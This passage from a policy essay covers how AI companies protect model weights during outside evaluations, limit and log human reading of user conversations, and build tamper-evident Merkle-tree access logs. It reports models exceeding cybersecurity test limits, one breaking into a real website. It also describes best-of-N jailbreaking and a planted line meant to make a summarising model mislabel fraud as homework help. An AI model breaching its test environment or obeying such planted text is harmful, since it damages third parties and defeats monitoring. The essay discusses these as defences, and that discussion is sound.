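Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, and suggest separating duties and appointing a liaison to reduce the risk further. The public cases partly support this view, since most involve carelessness rather than theft.

Hurel and colleagues describe an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained a document with guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. They date the exposure to July 2024, but the Business Insider article they cite appeared in July 2025. There is no evidence that anyone misused the contents. A limit on data leaving Anthropic's computers couldn't have prevented the exposure, because the document was small and the folder belonged to the contractor.

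In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in which its models exceeded the limits of cybersecurity tests run by outside organizations. Neither involved an evaluator taking a copy of a model. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute had given models internet access so that they could find their own tools, but hadn't told them how they could use it. The institute found 19 cases of models exceeding the test's limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model. In the other, the testing company Irregular had meant to keep its test offline, but a configuration mistake left it connected to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise.

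UK AISI noticed the problem three days after its evaluation began, then contained it within about an hour. A locked environment has to restrict the model as well as the researcher. A reviewer who checks files on their way out would have missed both incidents. Cutting off internet access would have prevented them, but it would also have made UK AISI's test less realistic. Evaluators could restore some of that realism by installing tools in the environment beforehand.

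Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help here, because a model that tampered with its test environment would change the software's fingerprint and stop the test. Their procedure takes fingerprints as the software loads, so it would need further checks during the test to catch such tampering. A fingerprint also wouldn't reveal a configuration mistake that was there from the start, unless someone noticed it when approving the software.

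### Who is responsible for each control

Besides rating the risks, Hurel and colleagues list controls for them. They make the developer responsible for all the technical controls, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for contracts and nearly all procedures. This is a shortened version of their list:

| Risk | Technical controls (developer) | Procedures (joint, except where noted) | Contract terms (joint) |
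|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Enclaves, no-export environments, watermarks in outputs | Session logging, staff screening | Destruction of data, protection of intellectual property |
| Reconstructing how the company built the model | Interfaces limited to the task | Need-to-know approval, review of queries (developer alone) | Ban on collecting outputs for distillation |
| Bypassing safeguards | Fine-tuning in isolation | Time limits, coordinated disclosure | Responsible disclosure |
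| Use for real-world harm | Tiers of access by clearance or purpose | Vetting of evaluators | Deadline for reporting dangerous abilities, protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Enclaves, tools that detect data leaving | Security training, plans for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Hardware security keys, least privilege | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access |
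| Access that outlives its purpose | Automatic expiry | Regular checks, termination checklists | End dates, search for dormant accounts |

The list doesn't include tampering with the model, even though Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change internals as the riskiest type of access. Fine-tuning in isolation addresses part of this risk. The company should also compare the deployed model's fingerprint before and after the project to confirm that the researcher changed only their own copy.

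UK AISI and Irregular ran the test environments in the August incidents, so they controlled the network settings that mattered. Making developers responsible for every technical control therefore doesn't fit those incidents either. The paper's summary says that it assigns responsibility to developers, evaluators or both, but its list assigns no control to evaluators alone. Where the evaluator runs the environment, the contract should make a named person on the evaluator's staff responsible for isolating it, and the developer should test that isolation before connecting the model.

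## Examining users' conversations while exposing few of them

Limits on copying do little to protect conversations, so a company has to control which ones people read and how many. At present, that control depends mostly on rules that companies write for themselves.

### Who may read a chat

By default, Anthropic's employees can't open conversations on its consumer plans. The exceptions are when a user agrees to share a chat while giving feedback, and when designated members of the Trust & Safety team need to read a chat to enforce the usage policy.

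OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read ChatGPT conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users and fix faults, handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs all access and requires these readers to complete security and privacy training first.

Google's reviewers, who include contractors, read some Gemini chats. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the company separates chats from users' accounts before sending them to contractors. If users switch off the "Keep activity" setting, reviewers don't use their future chats to improve Google's services, but may still read them to protect Google, its users and the public.

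| Consumer service | How long the company keeps an ordinary chat | When it keeps one longer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if an automated system flags it; up to 5 years if the user allows training (policy of October 2025) |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | For security or legal reasons, or if OpenAI has already removed the link to the account |
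| Gemini | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; 72 hours with "Keep activity" off | Up to 3 years if a reviewer has read it, even if the user deletes it |

None of the three companies says how many people can read chats, how many chats they read, or how often a flag is wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether ten people or a thousand have "need-to-know" access.

Some business customers can find out when employees view their messages, provided they use a covered interface. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feed that lists each time an employee views a covered message, with the time, a reason code and the employee's team, but not their name. Entries can arrive two business days late. Consumer plans are not eligible, so their users don't get this notice even for conversations about sensitive subjects such as illness. By comparison, patients in some countries can see who opened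 their medical records.

### Learning from conversations that nobody reads

Companies can have software read conversations so that people read fewer of them. The simplest method is automated flagging, in which a classifier checks every conversation and picks out those that look harmful. Flagging works badly when the harm is spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Each variation may look like an odd but harmless question.

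A classifier also finds only what someone has trained it to find. Anthropic built Clio, which it described in December 2024, to look for patterns that nobody had specified. It works roughly like this:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short note on what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns each note into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups those that are close together.
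3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "programming" to "fixing errors in web pages".

Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on invented conversations whose topics the researchers already knew. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation revealed the network.

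Anthropic promises that employees see no raw conversations when it uses Clio for research or to study overall use. An investigator looking into a suspicious account, however, may have to read the user's conversations before banning the account.

Others have since used similar methods. In 2025, OpenAI and a group of economists published a study of how people use ChatGPT. Models sorted the messages by topic, and no researcher read them. The same year, Google researchers published Urania, a version of Clio with stricter privacy protections. Its model writes summaries using only keywords that many conversations share.

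Summaries can be wrong, though, and a user can make them wrong on purpose. Someone planning a fraud could add a line to the chat telling any model that summarises it to describe it as homework help, and an analyst who sees only the summary would have no way to notice.

### Where anonymity breaks down

Minimum group sizes are supposed to stop a summary from describing one person. But if the minimum is 25 accounts, an attacker who knows a little about someone could create 24 accounts, fill them with similar conversations, and look for anything in the summary that he didn't write. The rule also fails if all 25 people work at the same hospital and are planning a strike, because the summary could reveal the plan to their employer without naming anyone.

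For safety research, the more serious problem is that the rule removes rare cases. Probably fewer than 25 people try to make a biological weapon in a given week.

Removing names, addresses and phone numbers helps protect users' privacy when a person reads a full conversation, but the remaining details can still identify someone. For example, a tool can delete a woman's name and leave "I'm the only vet on the island and my ex-husband is the mayor", which tells anyone who lives there who wrote it.

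In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for local gardeners and people with her surname. AI models can now do much of this work. In January 2026, the researcher Tianshi Li tested interviews that Anthropic had published without naming the scientists interviewed. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked 6 of 24 interviews to specific scientific publications.

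Deleting more text lowers this risk but can make the conversation useless. For example, an incident responder who wants to know which server an agent attacked needs the addresses that a privacy tool would remove.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids having to guess which details identify someone. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are the same except that only D contains a particular person's conversations. An analysis M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set of possible results S:

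P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The smaller ε is, the less the result can depend on any one person. With ε = 0.1, a result that had a 10% chance of appearing without your conversations has at most about an 11% chance with them. With ε = 1 the limit is about 27%. With ε = 3 the same calculation gives about 200%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

An analyst who counts how many people asked about a disease can add random noise, typically about 1/ε in size, to the count before publishing it. With ε = 1, the published number will be within 3 of the true one about 95% of the time. An error of that size barely matters if the true number is 800, but it hides the difference between 1 and 2.

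The guarantee weakens as the company publishes more. If it issues 52 weekly reports with ε = 0.1 each, the total ε for someone who chats every week can reach 5.2. The definition also covers only the conversations a person contributes. If twenty colleagues ask a chatbot about a woman's illness, leaving out her own conversations doesn't protect her.

Differential privacy suits questions such as whether more people are asking for medical advice this month. It can't pick out one dangerous user, because it guarantees that no single person's conversations change the result much.

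### From two million conversations to 120

Suppose a company wants to know whether people are using its model for online extortion. The numbers here are invented.

| Stage | Conversations | Share of the total | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week's use | 2,000,000 | 100% | Nothing |
| Flagged by a classifier | 4,000 | 0.2% | Nothing |
| Sorted into 50 groups | 4,000 | 0.2% | 50 short summaries |
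| Read in full | 120 | 0.006% | The text, with names removed |

The reviewer finds six of the summaries worrying and reads 20 conversations from each of those groups. That exposes about one conversation in 17,000.

Suppose 200 of the two million conversations actually involve extortion. The classifier flags 180 of them and misses 20. Of the 180, 150 end up in the six worrying groups and 30 in groups with harmless-sounding titles such as "business letters". The reviewer will probably see enough to recognise the problem, but nobody will look at 50 of the 200 conversations.

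The 30 cases that the classifier flagged are easier to find than the 20 it missed. Reading two conversations from each of the other 44 groups would expose 88 more conversations, with slightly better than even odds of turning up at least one case. The 20 missed cases are scattered among 1,996,000 other conversations. People would have to read about 278,000 of those, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding one.

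If the classifier misses a conversation, the evidence can also be lost. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the normal storage limit for business customers who connect their own software to Claude, but the company can keep flagged material for up to two years. If a hospital reports an extortion attempt 45 days after the attacker used Claude, investigators may still have the conversation if the classifier flagged it. Otherwise, it will normally have been deleted, and they will have to work from whatever the hospital saved.

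The company could make the classifier more sensitive:

| | Original setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Extortion cases caught, out of 200 | 180 | 196 |
| Innocent conversations flagged | 3,820 | 39,804 |

Catching each additional case produces about 2,250 more false flags. This may be acceptable if a flag only triggers another automated check, but not if it means that the company keeps an innocent person's chat for two years. It would be better to keep weakly flagged conversations for a shorter period, perhaps 90 days, and to extend it only if a second check confirms the suspicion.

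### When there are no records

Many banks, hospitals and law firms avoid these risks by buying zero data retention (ZDR), under which the AI company doesn't store prompts or answers after responding. This leaves the company with no stored conversations for employees to browse or thieves to steal.

Under strict zero data retention (ZDR), the AI company would have no transcripts to give investigators if a customer's agents carried out an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

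Companies keep some data even under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and that ZDR doesn't cover some features. Batch processing, for example, stores data for 29 days. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

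These exceptions help only if a system flags the conversation when it happens. Detecting an attack that shows up over a week requires storing that week's conversations. For this reason, Anthropic stopped offering ordinary ZDR on its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and began keeping conversations with them for 30 days. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read these conversations, through a controlled process, such as when a system has flagged the content.

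By contrast, OpenAI said in August that it could serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI also planned an option to store the conversations itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns its category and severity but doesn't see the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't check this at the time because OpenAI had not yet published the technical details.

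### Leaving the records with the customer

Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September 2026. It entered public beta in November, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. With every option switched on, it works like this:

1. The customer's staff or agents use Claude as usual.
2. The record of that activity goes into the customer's own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under the customer's encryption keys.
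3. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a stolen password.
4. They send any alert to the customer.
5. The customer's own staff read the conversations and decide what to do.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many firms wanted their own staff to review conversations because strict rules limit who may see legal papers or unpublished financial information. Customers can separately choose to use their own storage, use their own keys, or have reviews done without Anthropic's staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), but customers must pay for storage and find people to read the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*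 makes the same point about storage and staffing to security teams.

Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* states that once a customer disables its key, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour. Anthropic can still decrypt content that it preserves for an investigation, because it encrypts that content again outside the customer's key. It records this in the customer's feed.

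EFS works well against stolen passwords, because the customer is the victim and wants to know, but it is much weaker when the customer is misusing the model. If a small firm's owner is using Claude to plan intrusions, he learns from an alert to the firm that he should be more careful. OpenAI can still partly address this by suspending an account based on the category and severity alone. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify what happens if a customer ignores an alert.

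Anthropic also gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. This is hard to reconcile with its argument that effective detection requires stored data. Large customers are presumably less likely to be criminals, but criminals still have reason to steal their employees' passwords and use their accounts.

Cloud companies have an older way of giving customers control over who sees their content. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer who needs to see that content, usually to fix a fault, has to ask the customer first. Google's Access Approval works similarly.

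| Arrangement | Who holds the content | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Access Transparency | Anthropic | Nothing in advance; learns of staff access afterwards |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer | Storage, keys and who reads flagged conversations |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Whether to show OpenAI any text |
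| Microsoft Customer Lockbox, Google Access Approval | The cloud company | Whether staff may look, request by request |

Asking for approval works well for repairs, because the customer wants the fault fixed, but a suspect has every reason to refuse. Microsoft also doesn't ask for approval in some emergencies or when it receives a legal demand. Google's logs of staff access have gaps too, according to Google's *Access Transparency exclusions*, including access by its standard automated systems and cases where the law forbids Google to tell the customer.

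If the customer in the invented night-time incident had held the transcripts under EFS with every option on, the AI company's incident responder could still have paused the agents. But she would have had to wake someone at the customer to learn what the agents had left on the victim's server.

The contract should settle this beforehand. The customer could name a contact who must answer within 30 minutes during an active attack, and agree to preserve the records and give the victim the technical details it needs. If nobody answers, the agents stay off. These terms don't help if the customer is the attacker, and investigators may then need a court order.

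### Courts and outside researchers

A court can also give outsiders access to conversations that have nothing to do with a crime. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. That duty ended in September. It didn't cover business customers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI had never stored.

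In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' side 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed searching the sample itself and handing over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He found that users had enough protection because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI had kept, identifying details would be removed, and a court order limited the use of the material.

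The publishers had a reasonable case for a random sample, because with only the matches from OpenAI, they couldn't tell how common matches were or whether its search had missed any. But they didn't need people to read all 20 million conversations. Software that both sides had inspected could have compared every conversation with the articles, counted the matches, and released them with a small random sample of the rest to check for misses. A trusted execution environment would suit this well, because the question is fixed in advance.

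The order is still much less dangerous than AOL's release because only lawyers and experts bound by the court's rules may see the material. But removing names protects users less than it may seem, because a long conversation usually reveals more about its writer than a list of searches does.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates these services, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules for researchers' access took effect in October 2025.

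Researchers apply to the national regulator where the company is established. They have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge. They also have to show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU and can keep it secure. If the company doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, it has 15 days to ask for changes and must suggest another way to provide what the researchers need.

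This is close to a good internal procedure, with a stated question and an approver who doesn't work for the company. It is less clear how far it covers chatbots. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold, but the duty begins only once the Commission designates a service. A designation limited to search might not cover private conversations.

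### Consent, notice or legal duty

Consent is a good basis for using conversations to improve a product, because a user can refuse without endangering anyone, but the choice has to be real. OpenAI uses consumer chats for this purpose unless the user opts out, and many people never open the settings. For users in the EU and UK, Google mostly relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require consent, to improve its services and keep them secure.

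Investigating abuse can't depend on consent, because an extortionist would refuse. The justification is protecting other people, and it should extend only as far as the investigation. Anthropic's privacy policy goes further. According to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, Anthropic may use flagged conversations to improve its models, including for AI safety research, even if the user has opted out of training. In the worked example, 3,820 of the 4,000 flagged conversations were innocent. The users who wrote them did nothing to lose their opt-out, and the company should restore it once a check clears their conversations.

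Telling users that somebody has read their chat gives them a chance to complain, though it doesn't excuse an improper reading. Immediate notice could warn a suspect, but delaying it mostly avoids that. Anthropic already gives delayed notice to some business customers, even when the chat was read for a safety investigation. Anthropic could do the same for consumers, with a longer delay while an investigation is open.

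A business customer can also approve access without the consent of the people in the records. When a hospital agrees to let a reviewer open a conversation, the patient whose notes a doctor pasted into it has usually not consented. This is true of both EFS and Customer Lockbox, and is a reason to remove patients' details even after the customer approves access.

A legal duty can justify access without anyone's consent. Relying on one is practical for Article 40 because researchers who studied only people who agreed would miss many of those with something to hide. The company must provide access, but a judge or regulator still has to decide how much. Under Article 40, researchers must show in advance that they need the data they ask for. In the copyright case, ChatGPT's users had to rely on OpenAI to argue for their privacy, and OpenAI had its own reasons for resisting access.

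## Keeping an access log that cannot be altered unnoticed

To support a promise that few people read its users' conversations, a company needs to log every time someone reads one. The log also has to show who used the emergency override, who loaded an unreleased checkpoint and who approved it. The log is of little use if an employee can edit it unnoticed.

### What each entry holds

In the invented night-time incident, the responder unlocked 40 transcripts and opened 31. The access log might record one of those openings like this:

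| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Employee 2218, confirmed by her security key | Names one human rather than a shared account |
| Item | Transcript 17, with a hash of its text | Fixes which version she saw |
| Action | Read on screen | Separates reading from copying or changing |
| Time | 02:24:10 | Allows comparison with the rota and the incident |
| Reason | Incident 593: "Find which servers the agent entered and what it left there" | Gives a reviewer a claim to check |
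| Approval | Emergency override; privacy officer alerted at 02:20 | Shows which rule allowed the access |

Each transcript a researcher opens needs its own entry, because a single entry for the session wouldn't show which ones were left unread. The log should also include refused attempts, because someone who tries to open twelve colleagues' accounts and fails every time should have to explain why. For model weights, the action field needs enough detail to distinguish running a test on a checkpoint from exporting the file. The entry should also record how much data left the secure environment.

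When DeepMind (2017) was handling records for British hospitals, it promised to log all accesses to patient data "both by humans and by machines". An AI company should do the same, but if a classifier checks two million conversations a week, logging each check separately would make it hard to find the entries for the few conversations that people read. One entry per batch, naming the program and the set of conversations, would be enough for the classifier.

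### When the administrator is the suspect

Most systems write their log to an ordinary file or database, which the server's administrator can edit. An administrator could read his ex-wife's conversations and then delete the log entry that recorded it, and the log would still look complete. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider this kind of insider, who has enough access to subvert the logging system itself. Dividing the work among administrators, as the FFIEC advises, helps, but it fails if two of them cooperate or one steals another's password.

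Whatever else it does, the company should also put the log out of the administrator's reach. It can send each entry immediately to a server that another team runs, or to storage that allows each line to be written only once. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) cites an earlier version of this precaution. While hunting a hacker in the 1980s, Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a network computer, because an intruder can't delete a line that is already on paper. Schneier and Kelsey recommend sending entries straight to a trusted machine wherever the connection is good enough, and they state that cryptography alone can't prevent deletion.

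A printed log is less useful to an outsider who distrusts the whole company, because the company also owns the printer. That outsider needs a tamper-evident log, which lets them detect a later change or deletion even though they couldn't have prevented it.

### Chaining the entries together

Tamper-evident logs rely on hashes, which auditors also use to check software. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes, and changing one comma produces a completely different hash. The method works only if it is infeasible to find two texts with the same hash.

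In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i)

H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:02, Adams opens chat 511, ticket 80 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2. 23:40, Baker opens chat 702, no ticket | c21e | 58d3 |
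| 3. 23:55, Chen loads checkpoint 4, ticket 81 | 7b04 | e9f1 |

Baker, who runs the log, replaces his own name in entry 2 with Adams's. Anyone who recomputes the chain now gets 58d3 for that entry, while the log still has c21e. Baker can replace c21e with 58d3, but then the hash of entry 3 no longer matches, because it was calculated from c21e. So he recomputes that hash too.

Baker now has a consistent chain that ends in e9f1. His forgery fails only if someone whose records he can't alter wrote down 7b04 before he made the change. That one hash reveals an edit to any earlier entry, however many there are. The person holding it should also record the number of entries, since Baker could otherwise remove entry 3 and present the first two as the whole log.

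Schneier and Kelsey found a way to protect old entries even if nobody outside has noted the latest hash. The server that keeps the log starts with a secret key, A(0), which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the current key to stamp each entry's chain hash with a code that nobody can produce without that key. It then calculates the next key and erases the old one:

A(j + 1) = H(A(j))

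An attacker who takes over the server at 03:00 gets the current key and can compute all the later ones, but he can't recover the key for 02:59 because nobody can run a hash function backwards. He therefore can't produce a valid code for an older entry he has altered. The trusted machine still has A(0), so it can recompute every key and find the forgery.

The attacker controls everything the server writes from 03:00 onwards. Schneier and Kelsey warn that he might even record a phony attack hours after the real one. In a message that Travis H. (2006) quoted on a cryptography mailing list, Kelsey repeated the general caveat that these logs work only if the machine writes accurate entries in the first place. The trusted machine is also a weakness, because anyone who holds A(0) can forge the entire log. The design therefore defends well against a hacker on one server, but if the company runs both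 machines, it offers little protection to a regulator who suspects the company.

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

Hash chains are also slow to check. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain, the company has to supply a hash for every entry after it. Crosby and Wallach calculated that in a log of 80 million events this would take 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes, compared with about 3 kilobytes in their own design.

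They arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that let browsers recognise genuine websites, uses essentially the same tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, illustrate it with seven entries:

```
               root
            /        \
          k            l
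        /   \        /   \
       g     h      i     j
      / \   / \    / \    |
     a   b c   d  e   f   |
     |   | |   |  |   |   |
     1   2 3   4  5   6   7
```

The letters a to f are the hashes of entries 1 to 6, and j is the hash of entry 7. Every other hash is computed from the two beneath it, so g = H(a, b) and the root is H(k, l). (The real system puts different markers in front of entries and pairs so that nobody can pass one off as the other.) The company signs the root together with the number of entries, and an outsider needs to keep only this signed summary.

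An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the text of entry 4. The company sends c, g and l, and the auditor calculates:

1. d = H(entry 4)
2. h = H(c, d)
3. k = H(g, h)
4. root = H(k, l)

If the result matches the signed root, entry 4 is in the log. The auditor has seen none of the other six.

A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the auditor kept the summary, with root k, from when the log had four entries. The company now sends only l, and the auditor checks that H(k, l) equals the new root. If it does, the first four entries are unchanged.

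Most proofs need a few more hashes. If the old log had three entries, its root was H(g, c), and the company has to send c, d, g and l. The auditor rebuilds the old root from g and c, and the new one from all four hashes. If Baker had altered entry 2 in the meantime, b would be different, and so would g. He would then need a single value of g that gave both the old root and the new one, and he couldn't find one.

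Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A million entries need 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576:

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

| Entries in the log | Most hashes in an inclusion proof | Size | Average for a hash chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes | 16 kilobytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes | 16 megabytes |
| 80 million | 27 | 864 bytes | 1.28 gigabytes |
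| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes | 16 gigabytes |

A consistency proof has at most one more hash, so for a million entries it takes at most 672 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's figures differ from those in the table because they used 20-byte hashes and their proofs also included labels for searching the log.

Tamper-evident logging is fast enough that speed is no reason to leave it out. The prototype added and signed 1,750 entries a second on one core of an ordinary processor from the 2000s. If a company's staff opened 100,000 items a day, the log would have to add only slightly more than one entry a second on average. But the tree almost doubled the storage needed, adding 13.6 gigabytes to a 14-gigabyte log.

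### Why outsiders must hold the summaries

If the company has the only copies of its signed roots, it can change an old entry, rebuild the tree and sign the new roots, and all the proofs will then pass verification.

The company can also keep two logs. Suppose a hospital asks who has read its conversations. The company shows the hospital a log in which entry 5 records a routine maintenance job, but gives an auditor a log in which entry 5 records an engineer reading patients' messages. Both logs have seven entries, genuine signatures and valid proofs, so neither the hospital nor the auditor will find anything wrong unless they compare roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't solve this, and that users therefore have to trust each log's operator.

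The deception is at least hard to keep up. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, describes such a split as permanent and easy to detect. The company can never merge the two versions, so it has to prevent the hospital and the auditor from ever exchanging summaries. If they do, they will have two contradictory histories signed by the company.

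The company should send summaries of the log to outsiders often, because an insider can still rewrite any entry that those summaries don't yet cover. If the company sends one each midnight, someone who reads a conversation at 00:05 has almost 24 hours to remove the entry, compared with less than a minute if it sends one every minute. Even at 200 bytes each, a year of one-minute summaries comes to about 105 megabytes, which is small enough to store on a phone.

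Somebody also has to check the summaries. Crosby and Wallach point out that the company can safely tamper with the entries behind any summary it knows nobody will check. Outsiders can check a sample, provided the company can't predict which summaries they will pick.

### Independent witnesses

Auditors and customers rarely compare roots, so logging systems have begun to use witnesses. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains how they work. A witness stores the last summary it signed. When it receives a new one, it checks the consistency proof between the two and adds its signature if the proof holds, all without access to the log's entries. One honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown, but several are needed to rule out two parallel logs.

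Suppose a company has seven witnesses, and auditors accept a summary only if N of them have signed it. To show two different versions, the company needs N signatures on each, so at least 2N − 7 witnesses have to sign both:

| Signatures required, out of seven | Witnesses who must cheat for two versions to pass | Witnesses who can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
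| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |

Five looks like a sensible choice. If three witnesses are offline at once, researchers can wait for them to come back. The emergency override should work without fresh signatures because an incident responder can't wait, and the company should get the missing signatures as soon as it can.

The seven witnesses have to be independent of the company and of one another. Trusted custodians hold fifteen small devices built for this purpose, called ArmoredWitnesses, but one Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. For a log kept by Google DeepMind, those fifteen devices would count for little more than one witness. Transparency.dev wants more independent operators, and others are starting up. IPng Networks, for example, runs test witnesses that have post-quantum signature keys as well as ordinary ones, which is a good idea for a log that may have to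 serve as evidence many years later. Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its service has decent odds of running into bugs.

An AI company could recruit its own witnesses from several groups:

- **Government institutes**, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which have technical staff and don't depend on the company for income.
- **Large customers**, such as a hospital or a bank. Their own conversations are in the log, so they have a reason to care.
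- **Evaluation groups** such as METR. They understand what is at stake, but they rely on the company for access to its models, so they shouldn't make up the majority.
- **Rival AI companies.** A rival has no reason to cover for a competitor, and a witness sees no confidential entries.
- **A newspaper.** Crosby and Wallach mention publishing summaries in print, and nobody can recall yesterday's edition.

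Witnesses would learn only how fast the log grows. A burst of four hundred entries at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, for example, would suggest an incident. The company can hide such bursts by adding blank entries so that the log grows at a steady rate.

DeepMind planned a similar log for hospital data. *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017) announced a Merkle-tree ledger that would record each use of patient data and the reason for it. Hospitals or national bodies would verify that nobody had tampered with the entries, and staff at partner hospitals would be able to search them in real time. DeepMind was still building the system in June 2018, according to *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). Google later shut down Streams, DeepMind's app for clinicians, according to *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*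 (MobiHealthNews).

### What a perfect log can miss

A Merkle tree protects only the entries that someone adds to it. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes a log designed for medical records and for the phone records that British police request. It lists how each party might cheat. The most obvious way for the organisation that holds the data is to hand it over without logging the request. Suleyman and Laurie called this the problem of blind spots. They thought that ruling out secret access would take mathematical proofs about the software and expert audits of the code and the data centre, which is much more work than building the tree.

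A company can shrink the gap by making the log entry a condition of access. The storage system would keep each transcript encrypted and release the key only after checking an inclusion proof for the request. In Hicks and colleagues' design, too, the organisation holding the data is supposed to answer only requests that are already on the log. The service that releases the keys should keep its own count under a different administrator. If it has released 41 keys and the log has 40 entries, an auditor knows to investigate the discrepancy. These measures don't cover an unencrypted copy forgotten on a backup disk.

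The tree also can't establish that an entry is true. If the responder gives a made-up incident number as her reason, the log will preserve that number, and if she used a colleague's security key, it will preserve the colleague's name instead of hers. Neither the log nor a recorded session of the kind banks use can show whether she photographed her screen.

The time an entry was added is easier to verify, even if the server records a false one. If the entry is missing from the summary that witnesses signed at 10:00 but present in the one they signed at 10:01, the server added it during that minute. This prevents anyone from adding an approval on Thursday and passing it off as having been in the log since Monday.

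A failed proof shows that something in the log changed, but often not what changed or who changed it. To restore the original entries, the company needs full copies of the log on machines with different administrators. It must also keep AI agents with system permissions from writing to the log.

Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on whether the log's operator is behaving properly from the check for malicious entries, and warns that people often forget one or another of them. Logs of website certificates are public, so anyone can look for problems, and a site's owner can search for certificates they never ordered. An AI company can't publish its access log, so far fewer people can notice a bad entry.

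### Secrets in the log

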